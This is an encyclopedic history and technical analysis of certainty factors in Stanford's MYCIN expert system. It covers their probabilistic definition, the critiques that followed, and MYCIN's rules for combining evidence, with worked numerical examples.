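# Certainty factors in MYCIN and their interpretation in probability theory

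## MYCIN and the problem of uncertain rules, 1972 to 1975

Certainty factors are numbers between −1 and 1 that express how far a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a hypothesis. Researchers at Stanford University devised them in the early 1970s for MYCIN, a computer program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. Builders of other expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow class of problems, later adopted them. A factor of 1 means that the hypothesis is certainly true, −1 that it is certainly false, and 0 that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against it balances. The inventors defined these numbers through probabilities but chose the rules for combining them on intuitive grounds, and the rules were inconsistent with the definition. Much of the literature since 1975 is about this inconsistency and whether it matters in practice.

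### A consultant built from rules

MYCIN began in the spring of 1972 as a set of discussions between physicians and computer scientists at Stanford. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student new to artificial intelligence, made MYCIN the subject of his 1974 doctoral dissertation. Bruce Buchanan brought experience from DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that helped chemists work out the structure of unknown compounds. Two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, supplied the medical knowledge. The name comes from the ending shared by the names of many antibiotics.

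A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism from a culture, and a very sick patient may need treatment sooner. The physician must then choose a drug based on the patient's history and early signs, such as the organism's shape and how it takes a stain. Many physicians chose badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project's account of its origins, cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 340 hospital patients on antimicrobial drugs. A panel of experts judged 13% of the treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational. The Stanford group wanted a program that could stand in for a specialist when none was available.

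MYCIN held its medical knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 of them in the original system and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains the notation with a rule that comes to this:

> If the organism is gram-positive, and it is a coccus, and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is *Streptococcus*.

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad classes, and a coccus is a round bacterium. The hypothesis, h, is that the organism is *Streptococcus*, and the evidence, e, is the three findings together.

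The program worked through such rules backwards, from the question to the data. To establish an organism's identity, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and tried them in turn. The *Streptococcus* rule required the stain, so finding the stain became a new goal with rules of its own. If those rules failed to settle it, the program asked the physician. The program discarded a rule if any of its conditions was false. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a dialogue in which a user asks why the program has ruled out streptococcus, and the program replies that the relevant rule requires a coccus and the organism is not one.

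Chains of rules could run to several steps. In another of van Melle's transcripts, the program asks whether anyone added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture, and the physician types WHY. The answer bears, with strength 0.4, on whether the organism is only a contaminant of the sample. If it is not, a second rule concludes with strength 0.9 that there is significant disease, and a third then concludes with certainty that the organism requires therapy. Because each uncertain conclusion became a premise of the next rule, MYCIN had to carry the uncertainty forward. Users could also mark their own answers as uncertain. In one sample consultation, a physician names the gut as the suspected point of entry and puts a 6 beside the answer.

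### From "suggests" to a number

DENDRAL's rules had needed no numbers because they were categorical, meaning that the conclusion followed whenever the conditions held. But when Cohen and Axline talked about infections, the MYCIN team recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they used words such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". Some rules could also support a hypothesis while others counted against it. The team decided to attach a weight to each conclusion. They first planned to use probabilities from 0 to 1 as the weights and combine them with Bayes' theorem, which most medical diagnosis programs of the time used.

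Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence has come in. Take some invented figures. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 organisms in a hospital's cultures are *Streptococcus*. Before any test, the probability of h is 0.2. This is the prior probability, P(h). Suppose also that 95% of the streptococci show up as gram-positive cocci in chains, and that 7.5% of the other organisms do too. Then 190 streptococci and 60 others show the evidence, and streptococci make up 190 of those 250 organisms, or 0.76. This is the posterior probability, P(h|e), which one reads as "the probability of h given e". The theorem puts the same count into general form:

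P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e) = 0.95 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.76

P(e|h) and P(h|e) are different quantities, here 0.95 and 0.76, and much bad reasoning about tests comes from swapping them.

The arithmetic gets easier in odds. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a prior of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is P(e|h) divided by P(e|not-h), in this case 0.95/0.075, or about 12.7. Bayes' theorem then reduces to one multiplication:

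posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds = 12.7 × 0.25 ≈ 3.17

Odds of 3.17 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.76, as before. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and statisticians call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence.

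A second finding updates the probability in the same way, with the first posterior as the new prior. If the second finding has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise from 3.17 to 9.5 and the probability to about 0.90. Multiplying likelihood ratios in this way requires the two findings to be conditionally independent given h and also given not-h. They are conditionally independent given h if, once h is known to be true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(e₁ and e₂|h) = P(e₁|h) × P(e₂|h).

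It is easy to break the condition without noticing. If a second technician read the same slide and reported the same chains of cocci, multiplying the odds by 12.7 again would raise the probability from 0.76 to about 0.98, although the second reading adds almost no information. The computer scientist David Heckerman gives a less obvious example in *The Certainty Factor Model*. A Mr. Holmes receives calls from two neighbours, Watson and Mrs. Gibbons, about his burglar alarm. Even if Holmes already knew of a burglary, Watson's call would make him expect one from Mrs. Gibbons, because the alarm prompts both calls. The calls are therefore not independent, even given the burglary.

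### Bayesian diagnosis and its price

Programs had already been applying the theorem to patients for about ten years. Homer Warner and colleagues published one for congenital heart disease in 1964, and F. T. de Dombal and colleagues described another, for acute abdominal pain, in 1972. The usual design is now known as the naive Bayes model. Researchers also called it "Idiot Bayes", which Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, takes to refer to its simplicity and not necessarily its quality. The model assumes that the patient has exactly one of a complete list of diseases and that the findings are conditionally independent given each disease.

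Both assumptions can fail in practice. If the true disease is missing from the list, the program still divides all the probability among the listed diseases. Adding an "other" entry is of limited help because nobody knows what prior to give it or which findings it should produce. Szolovits judges that assuming only one disease at a time is a fair approximation for acute illness but often wrong when chronic illness is involved.

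Szolovits also points out a problem with the odds form that he says a number of papers overlook. When there are many candidate diseases, "not-h" includes all the others, and P(e|not-h) is an average over them, weighted by their probabilities. A gram-positive stain is likely if the alternative to *Streptococcus* is *Staphylococcus*, and unlikely if the alternative is *E. coli*. As other evidence changes the relative probabilities of the alternatives, the average changes, and so does the likelihood ratio. Treating the ratio as a fixed property of the finding is therefore a further assumption, beyond conditional independence given each disease.

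Dropping the independence assumption greatly increases the number of probabilities that must be estimated. Ten yes-or-no findings can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. The probabilities of the patterns must add up to 1, so a full description takes 1,023 separate numbers for every disease, compared with ten under conditional independence. Twenty findings would take more than a million numbers per disease instead of twenty. MYCIN in 1975 kept track of 65 attributes of patients, cultures, organisms and drugs, many with more than two possible values. A middle course is to group a few dependent findings and estimate their joint probability directly. The *Streptococcus* rule does something similar, since the expert weighed stain, shape and growth pattern together. This works for a handful of findings but soon becomes unmanageable if many overlapping groups of findings depend on one another.

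Few hospitals had the data for even the modest version. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a 1976 analysis of MYCIN's method, Adams thought probability theory had the firmest appeal of any approach to diagnosis, but he considered the lack of adequate data for estimating prior and conditional probabilities the main practical limit on Bayes' theorem. Seven years later, in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, Charniak (1983) reported that most researchers in medical artificial intelligence had rejected Bayesian statistics. They believed that its pure form needed an impossible number of parameters, and that the only way to avoid this was to make absurd assumptions of independence.

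The natural alternative was to ask physicians for the missing numbers, but their knowledge was not in that form. Stanford Hospital's laboratory could report that 82% of its *E. coli* samples were sensitive to the drug gentamicin. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, physicians seldom used such figures except intuitively, remembering that most of their recent *E. coli* cases had responded. An expert who says that chains of gram-positive cocci suggest *Streptococcus* is also reasoning from finding to organism. A Bayesian program needs the reverse, the probability of the finding given each organism, including organisms the expert was not thinking about.

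Shortliffe noted that one could write any conditional probability P(h|e) = X as the rule "if e is true, conclude h with probability X". This works for a single rule, but a problem arises when two rules apply to the same patient. Knowing P(h|e₁) and P(h|e₂) does not determine P(h|e₁ and e₂), which may be higher than both, lower than both, or even zero, depending on how the two findings overlap. A rule-based program still has to produce a number, but the rules do not contain enough information to determine it.

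The count of 1,023 is an objection to the full table of probabilities, but not to the naive model, which needs only ten numbers and which other groups were already using on patients. The objection to the naive model has to be that its independence assumptions are false. Replacing probabilities with a new kind of number does not remove that problem, because any formula that combines two weights without information about how the findings are related still assumes something about the relation. Shortliffe and Buchanan had good reasons to think that exact probability was out of reach in their domain, but those reasons did not show that another formula would assume less.

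### Knowledge in separate pieces

Arithmetic was only part of the appeal of rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* recounts that the group first tried a semantic network, a web of linked concepts, modelled on a program that answered questions about South American geography. Knowledge of infectious disease was ill-structured and hard to fit into this form. Cohen and Axline found rules easier to understand, and they could follow a chain of rules and criticise it. At each meeting, Shortliffe could use a working prototype to show them the consequences of what they had told him at the previous one.

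In its first grant application, in October 1973, the group proposed a program that would give advice, explain its recommendations and let experts teach it new rules. The last two aims favoured knowledge in small, self-contained pieces. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) examined what such rules contributed to a program that had to act as a consultant. Van Melle writes that every rule was intended to be "a single, modular chunk of medical knowledge". An expert could add, delete or change one rule without drastically affecting the program's overall performance. When a physician typed WHY, the program could answer, to a first approximation, by displaying the rule it was working on. Shortliffe deliberately did not link the rules in a decision tree, so that people could keep rearranging them.

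This put a demand on the numbers as well. The 0.7 in the *Streptococcus* rule had to mean something by itself, to an expert who was looking at that rule and no other, and it had to keep its meaning as the collection grew. An entry in a table of 1,023 joint probabilities does not behave like that. (Whether the strength of an uncertain rule can really stand alone became a dispute of its own in the later 1980s.)

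For these reasons the team moved away from a purely probabilistic reading of the weights, but they also did not want to invent numbers ad hoc. Buchanan and two members of Shortliffe's dissertation committee, Patrick Suppes and Byron Brown, urged him to give the weights a formal basis, and he spent months reading statistics and confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how evidence supports hypotheses. Suppes also pressed the group to state whether they were modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. They answered in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they wanted a program that reached decisions comparable to an expert's and that physicians could follow, rather than a model of either.

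Shortliffe and Buchanan published the result in 1975 as *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. They intended certainty factors as an approximation to conditional probability that a rule-based program could use, not as a rival to probability theory. They still considered rigorous probabilistic analysis the ideal standard for judging a physician's decision, but medicine seldom had the data to apply it.

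## Certainty factors defined as changes in belief, 1975

The expert behind the *Streptococcus* rule rated the support that gram-positive cocci in chains gave to *Streptococcus* at 0.7. If that number is a probability, P(h|e) is 0.7 and P(not-h|e) has to be 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported that the expert might well accept 0.7 as a conditional probability and still grow uneasy about the 0.3. The expert would not say that the same findings also supported "not *Streptococcus*" to degree 0.3.

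Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that the expert's number measured how strongly the findings supported the hypothesis and was not a probability. Read as a probability, it could make the expert seem irrational. The invented hospital from the previous section, where 200 of every 1,000 organisms are *Streptococcus*, helps show why the expert had a point. The probability that an organism is something else is 0.8 before anyone looks at the slide and 0.24 after the three findings. It would be odd to say that the findings support "not *Streptococcus*" when they cut its probability by more than two-thirds.

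The expert was therefore right to be uneasy, but this is not an objection to probability theory, which can express both how probable not-h now is and how much the evidence has changed that probability. The difficulty arises only when a single number is used to represent both.

### Support and probability in confirmation theory

Philosophers had already run into the same ambiguity. Rudolf Carnap popularised the phrase "degree of confirmation" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). According to Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper they had written in the mid-1980s, Carnap introduced the phrase mainly to distinguish probability as a degree of belief from probability as a frequency. He and others then also used it for the change in belief that a piece of evidence produces. The two can differ,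 since a physician may be nearly sure of a diagnosis and still count today's test result against it. Karl Popper, who used "corroboration" for a measure of change, objected to Carnap's inconsistent usage, and Carnap apologised for it in his second edition (1962). Horvitz and Heckerman suspect that this confusion contributed to the later one in artificial intelligence.

Shortliffe and Buchanan took two further ideas from this literature. One was Carl Hempel's paradox of the ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "whatever is not black is not a raven". A green vase seems to slightly support the second statement, so it should support the first equally, but hardly anyone feels that it does. Shortliffe and Buchanan read the paradox as a sign that support and probability are different.

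The other idea came from the philosopher Rom Harré, who argued that disconfirmation needs its own measure. Evidence that slightly confirms a hypothesis does not strongly disconfirm it, so subtracting the confirmation from 1 does not give the disconfirmation. The expert had said much the same about *Streptococcus*. MYCIN therefore used two separate numbers, the measure of belief (MB) and the measure of disbelief (MD).

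Shortliffe and Buchanan's formulas are more conventional than this background suggests. They use only the probability of the hypothesis before and after the evidence. Logically equivalent statements always have the same probability, so under these formulas the green vase supports both statements about ravens equally, which leaves Hempel's paradox unresolved. The formulas do distinguish how probable a hypothesis is from how much the evidence has changed its probability.

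### The definitions

Shortliffe and Buchanan began with the expert's personal probability. If P(h) is the expert's belief in a hypothesis, then 1 − P(h) is the expert's disbelief. Evidence that raises the belief lowers the disbelief, and MB is the fraction of the disbelief that the evidence removes. MD is the corresponding fraction of belief that unfavourable evidence removes. The certainty factor (CF) is the difference between them:

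MB[h,e] = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if e raises the probability of h, and otherwise 0

MD[h,e] = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h) if e lowers the probability of h, and otherwise 0

CF[h,e] = MB[h,e] − MD[h,e]

In the invented hospital, the findings raise the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.76. Disbelief falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and this drop of 0.56 is 0.7 of the original disbelief, so the expert's number of 0.7 would be exactly right there, although the posterior probability is 0.76. If another finding lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, belief would fall by 0.15, which is 0.75 of its original value, so MD would be 0.75 and the certainty factor −0.75.

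Taking a proportion has an advantage over subtracting the prior from the posterior, because conclusive evidence then always scores 1 if it favours the hypothesis and −1 if it counts against it, whatever the prior was. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and a rise from 0.9 to 1 are both gains of 0.1, but only the second proves the hypothesis. The proportionate measure gives about 0.17 for the first and 1 for the second. Irrelevant evidence scores 0 for any prior.

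The fraction for MB divides by zero when the prior P(h) is 1, and the fraction for MD does when it is 0. Shortliffe and Buchanan set MB to 1 in the first case and MD to 1 in the second. This fits badly with the idea of a change in belief, because a hypothesis that was already certain receives a factor of 1 from evidence that changed nothing. The convention does little harm, since nobody writes an uncertain rule for a conclusion they already consider settled.

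A single finding cannot both raise and lower the probability of the same hypothesis, so at least one of MB and MD is zero for each finding. MYCIN needed both measures because it totalled the evidence for a hypothesis separately from the evidence against it. The rules it used to combine evidence did not come from these formulas. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the probabilistic definitions gave the team an intuitive sense of what their measures might mean. The definitions also let other people work out the assumptions behind the combining rules.

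### One posterior, many certainty factors

The certainty factor depends on both the prior and the posterior probability, because its definition compares the two. In the table, the posterior stays at 0.76 and only the prior changes.

| Prior P(h) | Posterior P(h\|e) | CF[h,e] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
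| 0.95 | 0.76 | −0.20 |

In every row of the table, the physician is equally sure of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. The evidence accounts for nearly all of that belief where the prior was 0.01, leaves belief unchanged where the prior was 0.76, and lowers it where the prior was 0.95.

For the same reason, a more probable hypothesis does not always have a higher certainty factor. In an example from Adams, the same evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives them certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. This is right for a measure of change, but it causes a problem when a program ranks diagnoses by certainty factor, as MYCIN did, because a less probable diagnosis can rank higher.

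MB also depends on the prior, even when the finding stays the same. Adams uses an equivalent form of the definition in which, for favourable evidence, 1 − MB equals P(e|not-h) divided by P(e). In the invented hospital, 7.5% of the other organisms show the three findings, compared with 25% of all organisms. The ratio is 0.3, so MB is again 0.7. If the laboratory moved to a hospital where only 1 organism in 100 was *Streptococcus*, and the stain and growth pattern behaved exactly as before, about 8.4% of all organisms would show the findings. That is hardly more than the 7.5% among the others, so MB would drop to about 0.10. If half the organisms were *Streptococcus*, MB would be about 0.85. An expert's 0.7 therefore depends on a particular mix of patients that the rule does not mention, which is a problem because the number had to keep its meaning on its own.

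### Negation and the limit on sums

The definitions do dispose of the expert's puzzle. Suppose that e raises the probability of h. It must then lower the probability of not-h by the same amount, and the prior belief in not-h is the same quantity as the prior disbelief in h. So:

CF[not-h,e] = −(P(not-h) − P(not-h|e)) / P(not-h)

= −(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

= −CF[h,e]

The certainty factors of a hypothesis and its negation add up to 0, whereas their probabilities add up to 1. Evidence that supports *Streptococcus* to degree 0.7 therefore counts against "not *Streptococcus*" to degree 0.7, instead of supporting it to the troublesome degree of 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan found this result intuitively appealing. But it makes disconfirmation less independent than Harré had wanted, because the MD of a hypothesis always equals the MB of its negation.

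Another consequence concerns the distance between a certainty factor and the posterior probability. For evidence that confirms h, a little algebra gives:

P(h|e) − CF[h,e] = P(not-h|e) × P(h) / P(not-h)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the certainty factor never exceeds the posterior. In the invented hospital, the posterior is 0.76 and the certainty factor is 0.70, a gap of 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06.

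If the same evidence confirms several mutually exclusive hypotheses, their certainty factors cannot add up to more than 1. Their posterior probabilities add up to at most 1, and each certainty factor is no larger than its posterior. Shortliffe and Buchanan gave the example of an expert who, on the same evidence, assigns 0.7 to one hypothesis and 0.4 to another that excludes it. The posteriors would then have to be at least 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to more than 1.

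The limit is less natural than it looks if certainty factors are meant to measure support. Suppose there are ten equally likely organisms and a test eliminates eight of them. The probability of each survivor rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so its certainty factor is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A microbiologist might think the test strongly supports both survivors and want to give each of them 0.7, but the definition does not allow this. There is no matching limit on the unfavourable side, so each of the eight eliminated organisms gets −1.

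MYCIN's experts did not keep to the limit. In an internal memo of January 1976, Shortliffe told colleagues that they "often find that this rule is broken". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints a memo from that March in which Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, quoted the remark. The limit was probably hard to follow because an expert looking at the rule for one organism does not see the numbers that other rules assign to competing organisms. If the certainty factors for one body of evidence add up to more than 1, no set of prior and posterior probabilities could have produced them through the 1975 formulas.

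### "How much certainty?"

When writing a rule, the team asked the expert "how much certainty" they attached to their conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10, then divided the answer by ten to get the certainty factor. In practice, nobody computed MB or MD from probabilities. Adams thought this format suited physicians. He wrote that most of them were not used to thinking about disease in terms of probability ratios, and would be more willing to decide whether a finding tended to prove or disprove a diagnosis and then grade how strongly it did so from 0 to 10.

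However, an expert would naturally answer this question by picturing a patient with those findings and reporting how sure they would be of the diagnosis. That is a posterior probability, but the definition needs a change in belief, and the wording doesn't refer to what the expert believed before the findings came in. Someone in the invented hospital who answered this way accurately would say 7.6, which is close to the value the definition gives. A physician whose belief rose only from 70% to 76% would also say 7.6, though by the definition the rule deserves a 2. To match the formulas, the question would have to ask how much of the expert's remaining doubt the findings would remove.

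Horvitz and Heckerman maintain that the MYCIN team collected absolute degrees of belief where it needed changes in belief, citing a personal communication from Lawrence Fagan, a member of the project. *The Inconsistent Use of Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1985), a paper for the annual conference *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the broader charge that builders of expert systems elicit absolute belief and then use it as if it were a change in belief. It calls the practice counterintuitive and formally inconsistent. The *Streptococcus* expert's judgement is harder to classify. Accepting P(h|e) = 0.7 suggests a posterior, while refusing P(¬h|e) = 0.3 suggests a judgement of support, and the expert may never have had to choose between them.

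The project's own description of its certainty factors does not fully match either reading. Some factors came from published statistics. For example, a rule linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age drew on studies of how often each disease occurs. Most of the others, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, combined probability with costs and benefits. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive organism that resists most common antibiotics and often kills, to make sure that the treatment would cover it. A factor could also include the writer's doubt about the rule itself. A factor of 0.2 might mean that the findings raised the probability by a fairly precise 20%, or that the writer believed there was some positive association but was only 20% certain of it. An expert who put a rule's strength at 0.5 and was about 90% certain of that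 number had nowhere to record the 90%.

The numbers also look more like points on a verbal scale than measurements. They bunched around 0.8 and 0.2, and few were negative. The team guessed that experts liked 0.8 because it seemed less binding than 0.9, and noted that MYCIN ignored conclusions with a certainty below 0.2. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, chose his numbers more systematically. In early 1976 he worked out a scale in steps of 0.05, adjusting the numbers on various rules until they worked properly with the program's cutoff and combining functions. He then kept the scale fixed and placed each new rule on it by the relative strength of its evidence. This consistency is useful, but it ties the meaning of a number to the program's behaviour rather than to any physician's prior and posterior beliefs.

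Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that the numbers should ever be so exact. She passed on a warning from Ken Vosti, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, that even if the Stanford specialists agreed on the right factors, specialists on the East Coast probably would not. Yu replied that this was a reason to make the criteria explicit, because critics elsewhere could then see what they disagreed with.

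In *The Certainty Factor Model*, Heckerman also objects to asking experts to judge from findings to causes, as MYCIN's rules require. He cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to argue that people are usually more comfortable judging from cause to effect. How often a disease produces a symptom is a fairly stable property of the disease, but how strongly the symptom points to the disease depends on how common that disease and its rivals are, as the *Streptococcus* figures show. Heckerman's argument seems to conflict with the Stanford team's experience that physicians readily volunteered rules from findings to organisms. Both observations may be correct, since people can be willing to state a rule without being good at putting a number on it.

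### The defence from small priors

Shortliffe and Buchanan explained why a certainty factor could be mistaken for a conditional probability. If P(h) is close to zero, subtracting it from the posterior and dividing by 1 − P(h) changes the posterior very little, so CF[h,e] is approximately P(h|e). They thought this might explain why experts were willing to state their beliefs as conditional probabilities but would not accept the probabilities these implied for the negation. Even in such cases, they wrote, confirmation "still defies analysis as a probability measure".

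The approximation also served as a defence, because if change in belief and final belief are nearly equal, an expert who mistakenly reports the final belief still gives nearly the right answer. MYCIN's most important decision was the identity of the organism. There were many candidates, so with no information each would have a small prior. For 100 equally likely organisms the prior is 0.01, and a posterior of 0.7 corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.697, which no physician could distinguish from 0.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

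The argument is sound for a state of no information, but hospitals already know that some organisms are common. With a prior of 0.2, a posterior of 0.7 gives a certainty factor of 0.625, an error that is small compared with the imprecision of the experts' judgements. The error grows once a program has begun to collect evidence. Suppose that one finding has raised the probability of an organism from 0.01 to 0.7, and that the next raises it to 0.8. The second finding removes a third of the remaining doubt, so its certainty factor is about 0.33, far below the posterior of 0.8.

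Horvitz and Heckerman turn this into a formal objection. If the strength of a rule is the posterior P(h|e), and that strength stays the same whatever other evidence is present, then P(h|e) must equal P(h), and evidence can never change belief. Shortliffe and Buchanan had offered the approximation only for small probabilities, where P(h|e) and P(h) are both near zero and treating them as equal is harmless. But when a consultation makes progress, the probabilities soon leave that range.

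Buchanan and Shortliffe later conceded a more basic limitation. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, from their 1984 book on the project, they still call the assumption of small priors reasonable for organism identity. But they add that MYCIN used the same model for every uncertain parameter, including yes/no parameters, where one of the two values must have a prior of at least 0.5. The mistake can then reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose that 95% of organisms from one kind of culture reflect significant disease, and that some finding lowers the figure to 90%. By the definition, the finding counts slightly against significant disease, with a certainty factor of −0.05. A physician who takes the question to be "how much certainty?" will answer 9, and the finding will go into the program as strong evidence in favour.

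## How MYCIN combined certainty factors, 1975 to 1977

The expert supplied a certainty factor for each rule separately. When two rules about the same hypothesis succeeded for one patient, MYCIN needed a factor for both findings together, which the expert had not supplied. MYCIN could not calculate this factor from the original definition, because the probabilities of a hypothesis given each finding separately do not determine its probability given both.

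In the same invented hospital, 200 of every 1,000 organisms are streptococci. One finding occurs in 60 of the streptococci and 40 of the other organisms, and a second finding has the same frequencies. Either finding alone raises the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.6, so each has a certainty factor of 0.5. The certainty factor for the two findings together depends on how many streptococci and how many other organisms show both.

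| How the findings overlap | Organisms with both | P(h\|both) | CF[h,both] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same organisms show both | 60 streptococci, 40 others | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Conditionally independent given h and given not-h | 18 streptococci, 2 others | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| Only streptococci show both | 30 streptococci, 0 others | 1 | 1 |
| Only other organisms show both | 0 streptococci, 10 others | 0 | −1 |

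All four rows are consistent with the two factors of 0.5. A formula that uses only those factors must give the same answer in every row, so it can be right in at most one kind of case. MYCIN's formula gives 0.75, which matches none of the four. That value is too low even for conditionally independent findings, because the formula makes different independence assumptions, which Adams worked out in 1976.

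### What the formulas had to do

Shortliffe and Buchanan, in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, began with four criteria that any acceptable formula should meet.

MYCIN's method of combining evidence had to respect certain limits. The measure of belief (MB) should rise towards 1 as favourable evidence comes in, but reach 1 only if a piece of evidence proves the hypothesis. The measure of disbelief (MD) should do the same for unfavourable evidence. If the evidence is mixed, the certainty factor should fall between its value for the unfavourable evidence alone and its value for the favourable evidence alone.

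They also wanted proof to override all other evidence. If one finding proves the hypothesis, MD becomes 0 no matter how much evidence there is against it, and if one finding refutes it, MB becomes 0. A hypothesis that the evidence both proves and refutes has no certainty factor, because the rules or the data must contain an error.

The third criterion was commutativity, meaning that the order of the evidence should not affect the result. MYCIN needed this because it kept the rules about each topic in an arbitrary order, which Shortliffe says did not affect its advice. The last criterion was that missing information should not change the measures. Physicians often could not answer a question, and the program then ignored any rule whose premise it could not settle.

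Commutativity and the treatment of missing information are hard to dispute as criteria, and probability theory meets both. The criterion about limits is a stronger assumption than it looks. It excludes the third row of the table, where two inconclusive findings together prove the hypothesis, and the fourth, where two favourable findings together refute it. Such cases may be rare in medicine, but the criterion excludes them without evidence about how rare they are.

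### The four combining functions

The first function performs parallel combination, the merging of two rules that bear on the same hypothesis. For favourable evidence it is:

MB[h, e₁ and e₂] = MB[h,e₁] + MB[h,e₂] × (1 − MB[h,e₁])

The first favourable finding removes its share of the disbelief, and the second removes its share of what remains. MD follows the same formula for unfavourable evidence, and the certainty factor is again MB minus MD. If either measure reaches 1, the program sets the other to 0.

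In Shortliffe and Buchanan's example, one rule supports a hypothesis with strength 0.3 and a second supports it with strength 0.2. The first leaves 0.7 of the original disbelief. The second removes a fifth of the remaining 0.7, or 0.14, so the measure of belief (MB) is 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44. A third rule counts against the hypothesis with strength 0.1, so the measure of disbelief (MD) is 0.1 and the certainty factor is 0.44 − 0.1 = 0.34.

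MYCIN had to keep separate totals for MB and MD and subtract them at the end so that the order of the rules would not affect the result. If it had kept only a running certainty factor and the unfavourable rule had come second, the total would have gone from 0.3 to 0.2, and the last rule would then have raised it to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36 instead of 0.34. Keeping two totals took twice the storage.

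The second and third functions deal with statements joined by "and" or "or":

MB[h₁ and h₂, e] = the smaller of MB[h₁,e] and MB[h₂,e]

MB[h₁ or h₂, e] = the larger of MB[h₁,e] and MB[h₂,e]

For MD the functions are reversed, with the larger value used for "and" and the smaller for "or". MYCIN needed these functions mainly for the premises of its rules, which usually listed several conditions. Shortliffe gives the example of a rule that assigns an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. In his example, these conditions have certainties of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so the certainty of the premise is the lowest value, 0.6.

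Taking the minimum makes a premise only as certain as its least certain condition, which is reasonable when the conditions tend to hold together but not when they compete. In another of Shortliffe's examples, MYCIN assigns certainty 0.7 to an organism being *Streptococcus* and 0.3 to its being *Staphylococcus*. It cannot be both, yet the minimum gives "both" a certainty of 0.3, and the maximum gives "one or the other" only 0.7. If both organisms had small priors, their posterior probabilities would be at least 0.7 and 0.3, so it should be practically certain that the organism was one of the two. Nobody would write a rule that required an organism to have two identities, but a rule could easily test whether it was one of several.

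The last function handles serial combination, in which the conclusion of one rule is the evidence for the next. The expert states a rule's strength assuming that its premise is true. If the premise is uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the strength by the certainty of the premise, or by 0 if that certainty is negative. Shortliffe and Buchanan apply this to the *Streptococcus* rule, which has a strength of 0.7. The laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but reports the chains with a certainty of only 0.6. The premise's certainty is the minimum of the three, 0.6, so the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Likewise, the rule for the Enterobacteriaceae has a strength of 0.8 and contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

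The multiplication fits the original definition. In the hospital, 250 of 1,000 organisms show all three findings for *Streptococcus*. A report that supports the findings to degree 0.6 therefore raises their probability from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.70. *Streptococcus* has a probability of 0.76 if the findings are present and about 0.013 if they are not (10 organisms in 750). Weighting the two cases gives 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.013, or about 0.536. The rise from 0.2 to 0.536 corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.42, the same value MYCIN computes. This agreement depends on the report bearing on *Streptococcus* only through the findings it describes.

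MYCIN's result differs from the probabilistic one when the report is negative. If the laboratory were sure that the organism did not show the findings, the probability of *Streptococcus* would fall from 0.2 to 0.013, a certainty factor of about −0.93. MYCIN would instead discard the rule and leave the certainty factor for *Streptococcus* unchanged. A rule applied only when its premise held, so an expert who wanted the absence of chains to count against *Streptococcus* had to write another rule. The original program allowed an "else" clause for this purpose, but according to Shortliffe, the team later removed it because the rules seldom used it.

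### The cutoff at 0.2

MYCIN treated a condition as true only if its certainty exceeded 0.2, a threshold that Shortliffe says the team chose empirically. The program checked the conditions of a rule's premise in order and abandoned the rule at the first one that did not exceed the threshold. For yes/no questions, a certainty from −0.2 to 0.2 counted as not known.

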